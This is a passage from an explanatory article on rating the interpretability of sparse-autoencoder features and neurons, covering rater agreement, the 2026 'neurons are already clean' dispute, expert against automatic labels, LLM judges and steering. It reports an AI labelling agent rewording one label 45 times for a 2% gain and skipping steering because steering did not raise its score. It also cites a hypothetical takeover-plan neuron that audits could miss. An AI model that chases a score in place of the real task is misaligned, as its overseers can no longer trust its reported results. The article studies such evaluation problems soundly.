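That is weaker evidence of equality than it seems. The Gated study's interval implies how much ratings vary between features. If they varied as much in the JumpReLU study, a comparison between two of its designs would have a margin of error of about ±0.15 at the same 90% level. The JumpReLU study could then easily have missed a difference as large as the one in the Gated study. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 would take well over a thousand features per design.

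Neither study's data show how much its raters agreed with each other. Each rater received their own random sample of features from SAEs with many thousands, so almost no feature was rated by more than one person. This was a sensible use of a limited number of ratings, because 400 ratings of 400 features give a better estimate of the average difference between two designs than two ratings each of 200. But it also means the spread in the scores combines differences between features with differences between raters. Giving every rater the same 30 features as well as their own would have been enough for a first idea of which contributed more.

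*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (June 2024), applies SAEs to the output of attention layers, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Two of the authors rated the features and warned, more frankly than most, that their ratings would include false positives and false negatives. False positives are features that look interpretable but don't behave as the rater thinks, while false negatives have a meaning the rater missed. Missed meanings must be a particular risk with attention layers, because the deciding word may be far outside the snippet the rater sees.

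Wrongly rejecting meaningful features and wrongly accepting meaningless ones can cancel out in the total. If 70 of 100 features are meaningful, and a rater rejects ten of those and accepts ten meaningless ones, the reported figure is still 70%, which is correct even though the rater misjudged 20 features.

### How much agreement is more than luck?

Two people rating the same features can often give the same answer just by chance. If each says "yes" to 90% of features at random, without looking at them, they will on average both say "yes" to 81% and both say "no" to 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

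Chance-corrected agreement asks how much of the remaining room the raters actually filled. The usual version is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of features on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by luck, given how often each of them says "yes". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than luck. Two invented pairs of raters, each judging 100 features, can agree equally often and get very different values:

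| | Cautious pair | Generous pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 42 | 82 |
| Both say no | 42 | 2 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by luck | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

The generous pair may still be competent raters. If nearly all the features in the sample are easy to interpret, the raters have little to distinguish, and kappa will be low however well they rate. That is a reason to include some units that should get a "no". With three possible answers, weighted kappa can treat "yes" against "maybe" as a smaller disagreement than "yes" against "no".

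The BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues is one of the few with enough data to calculate how often annotators agree. The two annotators who judged each set of randomly drawn sentences agreed on whether it had a pattern for 18 of the 29 sets, or 62%. Annotators saw a pattern in about a third of their judgments, so chance alone would produce 56% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.14.

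An annotator working alone saw a pattern in 33% of the random sets, but both annotators saw one in only 14%. Low agreement is desirable here because the random sets mostly had no real pattern to find. The annotators were seeing different things in the noise, so requiring both to see a pattern removed many of the false positives.

Using a second annotator did not help with the random directions, because both annotators found patterns in them about as often as in real neurons. Adding raters removes mistakes peculiar to one person, but not mistakes caused by a misleading display.

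Raters can also agree that a feature is interpretable without agreeing on what it means. If one rater writes "coffee" and another writes "espresso", kappa counts this as agreement because both have said that the feature is interpretable, even though at least one of them has the wrong label.

### The cat-and-car neuron, looked at again

All of this assumes that a unit's interpretability doesn't change while people judge it. A dispute that began in October 2026 suggests that judgments can change greatly when the judges have new tools and look for different things. The dispute is about neurons, but everything in it also applies to a person reading a feature dashboard.

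On 15 October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are far easier to understand than the field had believed, and that researchers had misread the classic evidence to the contrary. He helped create the view he now criticizes, as a co-author of the 2020 work that presented a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

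Cammarata had seen that neuron's examples hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what they might all have in common and decided that it responds to V shapes. Hindustan Times describes the new reading as "pointy objects", though it mentions foxes and cars where Cammarata mentions cats and cars. The neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, V-shaped flames activate it too, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

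This is much better than a caption invented to fit the old pictures. The shape idea gives a reason to expect flames or pool tables, which "cats and cars" does not. The dobermann is also a useful near miss, since it is an animal's face of the wrong shape. But "pointy" and "V-shaped" are different labels. To find out which is correct, someone would have to try pictures of things like needles, which are pointed but not very V-shaped, and V-neck jumpers, which are V-shaped but not very pointed.

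If one of the rating studies had shown people this neuron's dashboard in 2020 and asked whether the neuron was interpretable, nearly everyone in the field would have answered "no". That answer would have been a false negative, and adding more raters wouldn't have corrected it.

Sometimes the rater needs knowledge more than imagination. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and saw that they contained "pr" words. A rater who couldn't decode the addresses or read Bengali would have called the neuron polysemantic, and reasonably so, given the evidence they had.

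Dashboards can also cause false negatives by leaving out information. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards writing "John" in response to two questions, one about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John). The inputs that activate the neuron look unrelated, and the automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. A rater who saw only the input examples would probably say the neuron isn't interpretable, while one who also saw the list of words it promotes might immediately say it is.

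### From 1.7% to 70%

The numbers in Cammarata's argument got more attention than the examples. Hindustan Times reports that in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It reports that with modern AI tools, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

Sampling error is a minor worry here, since with 500 neurons it puts the higher figure between 66% and 74%. The bigger problem is that the two percentages measure different things. Cammarata says the 1.7% came from the automated labelling project he had started at OpenAI, not from his own reading of neurons, and that it was the result "by our most generous measure". By the stricter standard in OpenAI's announcement, a simulation score of at least 0.8, the share was only about a third of one per cent. The 2023 figure could therefore vary fivefold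 with the choice of threshold alone.

Having one main meaning is a much easier standard to meet. The people who correctly named the "bodies of water" feature in the bird photographs had an average simulation score of 0.63, so their explanations would fail the 0.8 standard. Yet most of them would surely have said yes if asked whether the feature had one main meaning.

The same goes for the other large number in the essay, an estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. About another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Mowshowitz objects that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not "apples-to-apples", and he is right, because the model, the measure and the unit all differ. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose positive and negative activations have unrelated meanings can be counted as one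 neuron with two meanings or as two poles with one meaning each.

| Share | What it counts | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3% | Neurons whose automatic label scored at least 0.8 | GPT-2 XL | OpenAI |
| 1.7% | Neurons interpretable by the 2023 project's most generous measure | GPT-2 XL | Cammarata |
| About 70% | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | GPT-2 XL | Hindustan Times |
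| About 90% | Neuron poles with one main job | Qwen3-32B | Cammarata |
| About 97% | Neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures, going by strong activations in small samples | Not specified | Cammarata |

Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the percentages. He writes that he kept a rough number in because early reviewers felt lost without one. He adds that the number depends on how far down the activation range you look and what you count as one thing.

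His work on image models is a fairer comparison. When he and his colleagues first studied the old vision network InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After he improved the architecture without changing its size or training data, he judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Better tools can't be the whole explanation, because when he retrains the original architecture and examines it with today's tools, its deep layers are still messy. A blinded rater would make this much more convincing, though, because he knew which version he was looking at and had a theory about which would be cleaner.

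The reassessment also bears on the 2023 SAE result, in which features scored 12 points and neurons 0 when one person had to think of an interpretation for each. If that person lacked the tools to see what the neurons were doing, some of the gap came from the lack of tools. This doesn't justify dismissing the whole gap, because Bricken and colleagues studied a tiny one-layer model, and Cammarata himself thinks that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise.

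### What counts as one meaning

Much of the disagreement is about where one meaning ends and another begins. Cammarata attributes most of the neurons that still look mixed to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's response spreads during training from one pattern to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

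Whether this neuron has one meaning depends on what the rater wants to know. Someone who wants to know how it came to be this way can reasonably say it has one, but someone who wants a label that predicts when it fires will need at least two. These raters might give different answers on a yes/maybe/no form even if they saw the same dashboard and understood it the same way.

Weak activations cause a similar problem. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. A rater who looks only at the strongest activations would conclude that the neuron represents the ship, while one who also looks at weaker activations would conclude that it represents the historical period. Cammarata adds that some of this neuron's supposedly unrelated activity is the neuron detecting that the next word is "boat", which the tool missed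 because it only looked at the preceding text.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard has become too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Two of the most experienced people in the field therefore reached opposite verdicts on the same examples, though neither is obviously careless.

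The risk in Cammarata's view is that a clever person can find a common thread in almost anything. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, illustrates his idea with an invented neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The common thread is that they all come from Italy. This explanation is satisfying, but it is also the kind that someone determined to find one would come up with. Before accepting it, a researcher could check whether the neuron fires for an Italian violin but not for a French sports car.

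In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) largely agree that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what you treat as a single concept. They also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic. They prefer to ask what a neuron does inside the network. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they trace which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then group activations that work in the same way into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect.

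This moves the judgement from a person's sense of what belongs together to something measurable in the network, and they also test the resulting descriptions. A judge model that reads only the description can predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire on a passage. That figure comes from telling activating passages apart from random text, so it is little evidence of how well the judge would handle near misses. In a harder test, they wrote new text from the descriptions, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A description must be at least partly right for that to happen, but it could still miss other things that the neuron responds to.

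Shone and Dunlap also changed the question, by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that helps with cooking in one text and with tax law in another would pass this test, because it never contributes both at once. That may be enough for the model, since the rest of the text makes clear which concept applies. But a person reading the neuron's dashboard would still see texts about both cooking and tax law.

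### How much a partial account is worth

Nanda's other objection would apply even if all raters agreed. He argues in Hindustan Times that we may be able to explain some of what a neuron does, but that it will be hard to guarantee the explanation is complete. The newspaper gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that turns out to be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. People rating the two neurons separately would confidently call both interpretable and miss what they do together.

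How serious this is depends on what the ratings are for. A small share of unexplained neurons is acceptable if the goal is to understand roughly how a model recognises cars, but not if the goal is to show that a model contains nothing dangerous. The dangerous part could be among the unexplained neurons, or in a weak secondary response that a neuron's label doesn't cover.

That share also amounts to thousands of neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token for its predictions to stay nearly as good. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller fraction of their total. The biggest dense Qwen3 model tested, with 14 billion parameters, needs about 187,000 per token. Cammarata estimates that 2% to 4% of poles in a bigger model of the same family are not understood. If the same share applied to these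 neurons, roughly 3,700 to 7,500 of those needed for each token would be unexplained. The calculation is rough, and most of those neurons are probably harmless.

Cammarata replies that explanations support each other. As the map of a network fills in, each neuron's label has to fit with the neurons that feed it and the ones that use it, so a wrong label becomes harder to keep, like a wrong answer in a crossword. If he's right, neurons are judged least reliably in isolation, and the same should be true of a feature on its own dashboard page. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the language-model audit behind the 90% figure is preliminary. inneratom-ai plan to test that figure with a labelling study but had reported no results by the end of November. The study would be most useful if at least two people labelled each neuron independently, with some random directions mixed in.

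## Do experts with full tools write better labels than automatic methods?

In the most direct comparison so far, experts' labels scored far below automatic ones, even though the experts could read weak activations, type in new text and steer the model. With those tools, experts should be better at finding a feature's meaning than raters who glance at a dashboard. Whether their labels were worse depends on what the score measures.

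### Human labels in the first comparisons

When OpenAI introduced the simulation score in 2023, its researchers used it to score labels written by hired contractors as well as labels written by GPT-4, then the company's best model. The contractors' labels scored higher than GPT-4's.

GPT-4's labels were a weak baseline, because most of them scored poorly. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported an average score of only 0.151. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether neurons fired on all the texts their labels described and on no others, and whether they influenced the model as the labels implied. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons showed little or none of the causal effect the labels implied. Models were also worse than people at applying labels, although larger models did better,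 according to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*.

By October 2024 the order had reversed, with automatic labels scoring higher than an expert's. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had four experts label some neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The expert with consistently higher scores, a coauthor of the paper, then labeled 100 randomly chosen neurons. This expert saw the same kind of examples as the automatic method and could check a draft label's simulation score before revising it. On new text, the expert's labels scored 0.55 on average and the automatic labels 0.61.

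The automatic method had two advantages. It wrote 25 drafts per neuron and kept the best, while the expert wrote about three. The researchers had also trained the judge model on labels from a similar automatic method. With a judge that had no such training, the expert averaged 0.34 and the automatic method 0.38.

Gaps this small can come from wording. For one neuron, the expert wrote "Terms related to reinforcement learning" and listed seven examples. The automatic label was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", with three examples. Most readers would consider these the same label, but the expert's scored 0.74 and the automatic one scored 0.83. That difference is larger than the average gap between the two methods.

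### What goes wrong with automatic labels

The comparison with full tools used Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI that grew out of the work of Paulo and colleagues. In their version of the method, a language model reads 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each and writes a label, and a judge model then tests the label. Delphi calculates a fuzzing score as well as the detection score. To calculate the fuzzing score, software marks some words in each text, and the judge uses the label to decide whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

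Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Delphi's labels as part of the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a research programme in AI alignment. They took the first 50 features of a *Gemma Scope* SAE for Gemma-2-2B and held each label to five criteria. It had to account for most of the feature's activations, take no more than two brief sentences, allow for edge cases and weak activations, set clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen labels, or 38%, failed at least one of these:

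- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output.
- Two were factually wrong. One said "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were accurate but hard to use. One spent 89 words listing days of the week and time ranges for a feature that responds to dates and times in formal event announcements.

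Parkhamchuk and Payne set a demanding standard, and 38% of the 50 labels fell short of it. With so few features, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 26% to 52%. The choice of criteria matters at least as much as the sample size. Only two labels were plainly false, and someone who just wants to know where a feature fires might accept several of the other failed labels.

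### Experts against the pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared three sets of labels for 27 features. Experts wrote one set using Neuronpedia, including its text tests and steering. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe these experts only as "human expert mech interp researchers", without saying how many there were or whether the two of them were included. If there were only one or two experts, the results could partly reflect how those individuals write.

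The second set came from an AI agent with similar tools, and the third from Delphi. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the automatic labels and judged all three sets.

| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

Much as a careful person would, the agent read examples from across the activation range, formed a hypothesis, and tested it by writing sentences that should or should not activate the feature. For instance, it tried sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate one feature. They didn't activate it, and the agent concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence. The agent also corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition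 "on", but the agent recognised that it responds to nouns connected with television.

None of this raised the agent's average score above Delphi's, and it cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million labels would cost $200, or $0.0002 each.

The experts' detection score is surprisingly low, given that they had tried their labels on real text. If half of the test texts activate the feature, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests, the experts scored only eight points above the 50% expected from guessing.

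The experts' labels came within two points of the other methods on the embedding score. For this score, an embedding model checks whether activating texts resemble the label more than silent ones do, so no judge has to decide whether a text fits. The experts' labels were therefore probably about the right subject, and most of their shortfall seems to have come when Claude Haiku 4.5 used them to make yes-or-no decisions. However, the embedding score is lenient. For a feature that responds only to espresso, the labels "coffee" and "espresso" would probably both score well.

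### The "so far" feature

A more detailed label can score lower on detection than a simpler one. For one feature, the expert wrote that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59%, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

The expert's label fits every passage that Delphi's label fits, plus any others that contain "thus far" or "to date". If a judge applied both labels literally, those extra passages could lower the score by 38 points only by making up more than a third of the test, with none of them activating the feature. Both phrases are much too rare in ordinary text for that, so the gap must come mainly from how the judge used the expert's label rather than from its content.

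If half of the texts activated the feature, a judge could score 59% by correctly rejecting every text that didn't activate it but recognising only 18% of those that did. The judge may have misinterpreted the description of words inside phrases, or required a passage to meet all the conditions at once.

The example doesn't show that the expert's label was much better, though. Delphi's label scored 97.5% on the same half-and-half test, so the judge missed at most 5% of the activating texts. Either the feature rarely activates on "thus far" and "to date", or the judge counted them as matches for "so far". Either way, the expert's extra detail could have raised the score by at most 2.5 points.

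That detail could still help a reader. The three phrases mean the same thing, which suggests that the feature responds to the idea of "up to now" and not just to two particular words. The label "phrases meaning up to now" might have kept the expert's discovery in a form the judge could apply.

### Were the experts' labels worse?

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the judge gave the experts' labels lower scores because they were thorough. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top examples and look much noisier. The experts added qualifications to account for these weaker activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne believe the qualifications made the labels more accurate but harder for a language model to apply.

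Labels that describe a feature's output are also at a disadvantage, because the detection test measures how well a label identifies the texts that activate the feature. For one feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

EleutherAI ran into the same difficulty in July 2024 with a feature that fired on assorted function words and punctuation. The feature made sense only once the researchers saw that it promoted words such as "her" and "she". A judge using the label "promotes gendered pronouns" would have to work out when the model was about to write one.

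Such mismatches may be common. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 215 features that had good descriptions of both the activating text and the effect on the output. For 70.7% of them, the two descriptions differed in meaning. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. If an expert's label describes both the activating text and the effect on the output, a detection test measures only the part about the activating text.

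Parkhamchuk and Payne overstate the problem when they call the automatic labels for output-related features wrong. Delphi's label for the "applications" feature was a good guide to where the feature fires, but it was incomplete because it left out the feature's effect on the model's output.

Some of the experts' labels may have been worse at predicting activations. If a qualification correctly describes the weak activations, it should help a capable judge on any test that includes them. One expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, seemed accurate in manual tests but scored only 30.5% on detection. A label with no information should score about 50%, so this one consistently misled the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge may have misunderstood "nonstandard", or the feature may usually fire on text quite unlike the sentences used in the manual tests, in which case the label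 was at fault.

In the study by Choi and colleagues, the expert could see the score and rewrite labels to improve it, and finished only 0.06 behind the automatic method. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts instead wrote to satisfy the five criteria, and finished 27 points behind on detection. The studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but much of the larger gap probably came from writing labels for a purpose other than a high score. In 2024, after one of its researchers had labelled 35 features by hand, EleutherAI warned that people do not always aim for high detection and fuzzing scores, and that labels people consider good may need other measures.

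Other experts have made the opposite mistake and written labels that are too general. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined expert labels for 722 features from an earlier project. The labels averaged three words, and only 235 of them were distinct. The experts had labelled 101 features "plural nouns", which may be true of each one but doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Expertise alone therefore doesn't determine how detailed a label is, and the instructions given to the experts probably matter a great deal.

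Precise labels would have a better chance of outscoring vague ones if the test texts were harder. When EleutherAI replaced random non-activating texts with texts that activate similar features, detection accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance. Some of that drop came from a flaw in the test, because similar features often fire on the same text and the researchers had not removed these overlaps. With the overlaps removed, a label that describes a feature's limits should score higher than one that names only its general subject.

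Researchers could also have people apply the labels. Oikarinen (2026) budgeted about $2.20 per neuron-label pair for the crowd-sourced study in *Beyond Top Activations*, with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. At that price, testing all three labels for Parkhamchuk and Payne's 27 features would cost about $180. Long passages would take more time and money, and the ratings would be imprecise, since Oikarinen expected an error of 20% to 25% in the resulting correlations. But the test would show whether people have as much trouble applying the experts' labels as Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

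### Does the quality of the SAE set a ceiling?

Based on the scores, Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that feature splitting, absorption and polysemanticity in the SAE limit how high any method can score on these features, and that all three methods may be close to that limit. They call their evidence for this weak.

The experts' results don't show the highest score a label can get, since Delphi scored much higher on the same features. The experts may have written worse labels, or the judge may have undervalued them. If the judge undervalued them, we can't use their low scores to estimate how well the best possible label would do.

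The similar results for Delphi and the agent look more like a shared limit, especially as their scores correlated at 0.81 across features. But the same model wrote and judged both sets of labels. The agent also drifted towards Delphi's style because that style scored well. In one run, it reworded a label 45 times seeking a 2% gain, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, which could have exposed the output-related features, because the findings did not raise its score.

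The best evidence that neither Delphi nor the agent had reached a ceiling comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne's own work. They wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept whichever label scored highest, and it beat both methods.

They also grouped the 27 features by the share of each feature's activations that came from its most common token. The scores below are averages of the detection, fuzzing and embedding scores.

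| Share of activations from the most common token | Features | Best method for each feature | Experts | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 89.5% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 87.2% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 77.6% |
| Less than 10% | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 76.2% |

The best scores fall as activations spread over more tokens. Three of the groups have only five features, so the exact figures mean little, but it makes sense that such features are harder to label. They aren't necessarily flawed, since a feature for sarcasm would have no dominant token but could still have one consistent meaning.

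A better test is to change the SAE and keep the labelling method the same. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with five kinds of SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The paper's method, also called C2R, adds a training penalty that discourages similar features from dividing a concept between them. It reduced splitting and absorption compared with Batch TopK, the design it builds on, but label scores rose only from 0.921 to 0.924. Matryoshka SAEs, which had even less splitting and absorption, scored 0.912.

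So reducing two of the faults that Parkhamchuk and Payne blame made almost no difference to the scores. The type of SAE does matter somewhat, since ordinary TopK SAEs scored only 0.876. The measure may also be too crude to detect the improvement. If absorption makes a feature miss a few specific words, the 15 texts in a test will usually contain none of them.

Liu and colleagues instead kept the *Gemma Scope* SAEs fixed and improved the labels. Their agent describes what activates a feature and which words it promotes, then revises the description for up to ten rounds. A language model writes new texts to test the input description, including some that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. Across 250 features, the combined score on these texts rose from 83.3% to 93.3%. The score for the output description, which subtracts points for including words the feature suppresses,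 rose from 32.5% to 69.5%.

The agent revised its descriptions to raise these same scores, so some of the gain may come from tailoring the descriptions to the scoring method. Its features also came from different layers than Parkhamchuk and Payne's. But the SAEs did not change between revisions, so they cannot explain why the first descriptions scored lower than the last. Faults in an SAE surely limit how well anyone can label some features, but there is no good evidence yet that current labels have reached that limit.

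### How often people agree with a language-model judge

Nearly all of these scores depend on a language model applying labels as a person would. Jin and colleagues tested this on 30 features with three annotators recruited from a university. For each feature, each annotator read activating texts, wrote a label, and used it to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature, making 450 predictions in total per person. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, made the same predictions from a label that a language model had written.

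| | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that matched GPT-5-mini's | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Correlation between scores per feature | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The match rates mean that each annotator disagreed with GPT-5-mini on only 10 to 15 predictions. Whether this is strong agreement depends on how many of the texts activated the features. Someone who answered "no" to every text without reading it would match a perfect judge 93% of the time if one text in 15 activated the feature, but only 67% of the time if five did.

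In the sample task that Jin and colleagues show, the feature responds to words for round shapes, and five of the 15 texts describe something round. If that proportion is typical, a 97.3% match corresponds to a kappa of about 0.94, which is excellent. If only one text in 15 activated the feature, kappa would be about 0.78, and a dozen disagreements could involve 40% of the 30 activating texts among the 450. Separate match rates for activating and non-activating texts would resolve this uncertainty.

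Unlike the match rate, the correlation of 0.74 compares scores for whole features. Each feature gets one score from a person's predictions and another from GPT-5-mini's, and the correlation measures how consistently the same features score well on both. It is lower than the match rate suggests because most features score close to the maximum, so one different answer out of 15, which moves a score by almost seven points, can easily change a feature's rank. GPT-5-mini is therefore a better substitute for people when researchers average over many features than when they want to know which individual labels to trust.

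Neither number measures whether the people were right. GPT-5-mini predicted correctly for about 92% of texts on the two kinds of SAE that supplied the 30 features. If those features were typical, it made about 35 mistakes in 450 predictions. The answers were yes or no, so anyone who agreed with one of its mistakes was also wrong. An annotator who disagreed with GPT-5-mini only 15 times would then have shared at least 20 of its mistakes. The examples evidently misled the people and the model in much the same way.

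### Researchers as judges of their own methods

Liu and colleagues compared their automatic scores with the judgement of two researchers experienced with SAEs. The researchers rated 40 features independently, without seeing the automatic scores. They rated how plausible the agent's account of each feature was, particularly the link it proposed between the activating text and the effect on the output. With all the ratings reduced to pass or fail, one researcher agreed with the automatic score on 38 features and the other on 37.

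Unequal classes are less of a problem here because the sample deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores. The two researchers agreed with each other on 37 of the 40 (kappa = 0.83).

However, a sample like this can make agreement look better than it would be on ordinary features, because clear successes and clear failures are easy to recognise. The automatic scores had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two researchers' ratings. When a second language model rescored the features from the full experiment, its scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with the original scores, and the two models agreed on 80% of pass-or-fail decisions.

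The researchers were also judging plausibility, which is easier to agree on than a prediction. Nearly anyone would accept that a feature could link tourism to Malibu, but that doesn't show whether the next passage about tourism will activate the feature. The two researchers agreed on only 70% of features when they judged the more specific question of whether a feature's input and output had the same meaning, related meanings or no clear connection.

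Liu and colleagues do not make clear whether the two researchers helped write the paper. Authors are weak independent judges of their own methods because they know which result they hope for and have usually helped decide what counts as a good label. Hiding the automatic judge's scores stops authors from copying them, but they may still agree with the judge because its instructions contain their own ideas. Someone with a different view of what a label is for might disagree with both the authors and the judge.

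The same problem affects Parkhamchuk and Payne's claim that their experts wrote better labels. The experts wrote their labels to meet the five criteria, and Parkhamchuk and Payne call the labels better because they meet those criteria. For a fairer test, they could mix the experts' labels with Delphi's, hide the source of each label, and have people from outside the project use the labels to predict real activations.

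## Does changing a feature's strength confirm its meaning?

A label can predict every activation correctly and still be wrong about how the feature affects the model's output. Steering tests that effect by raising or lowering the feature's strength while the model writes, then checking whether the text changes as the label implies. This test has the advantage of being partly independent of the examples used to write the label. Templeton and colleagues wrote their labels from text that activated the features, then steered the model on prompts where the features were inactive. They considered the match between the labels and the steered outputs compelling evidence that the labels were right.

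### What happens when someone moves the slider

For each token, the software runs the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ through the SAE, replaces one feature's activation with a chosen value $\alpha$, and decodes the result. Because the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is imperfect, decoding alone would change the text even if nobody had touched the feature. The software therefore adds back whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out these steps, which amount to

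$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\alpha} + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\alpha}$ is the reconstruction with the feature set to $\alpha$, and the bracket is the reconstruction error. The decoder only adds up directions, so every other feature cancels out:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

In this version, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's ordinary activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. If the user sets the activation to 10, the vector gains 8 units of the direction on a token where the activation was 2, and 10 units where the feature was inactive. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the user compares the resulting text with what the model writes without steering.

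Templeton and colleagues' feature for errors in code shows how persuasive changing a feature's strength can be. When they gave the model correct code and set the feature to three times its highest normal activation, the model wrote an error message. They then gave it code with a misspelled variable and set the feature to a large negative value, and it predicted the output the code would have produced without the mistake. With a small change to the prompt, it also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on the exact wording.

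The label "errors in code" predicts both results, neither of which would be expected from "computer code". Most steering results rule out fewer alternative labels. When Templeton and colleagues turned up their transit infrastructure feature, the model mentioned a bridge, a result that fits the labels "bridges" and "ways to cross water" just as well.

Getting the expected effect from changing a feature's strength supports a claim about what the feature causes, but it doesn't establish how broad the label should be or when the feature activates. A feature that makes the model write Arabic could still activate on plenty of text unrelated to Arabic.

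A failed test is harder to interpret. The label may be wrong, or the feature's strength may be set too low to matter or so high that it ruins the text. The label may also describe the feature's inputs accurately even though the feature has little direct influence on which words come next.

### Detecting a concept without producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often this last problem arises. They started with the 20 output words that each feature promotes most, the same kind of list a dashboard shows. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on that list. Its output score measures whether steering makes the model more likely to write a word from the list.

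To get the output score, they turned the feature up sharply after the neutral words "In my experience," and found the listed word that ranked highest among the model's predictions. If that word has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ words, they calculate

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. A score near 1 means that steering almost guarantees a word from the list.

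They scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma models. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both.

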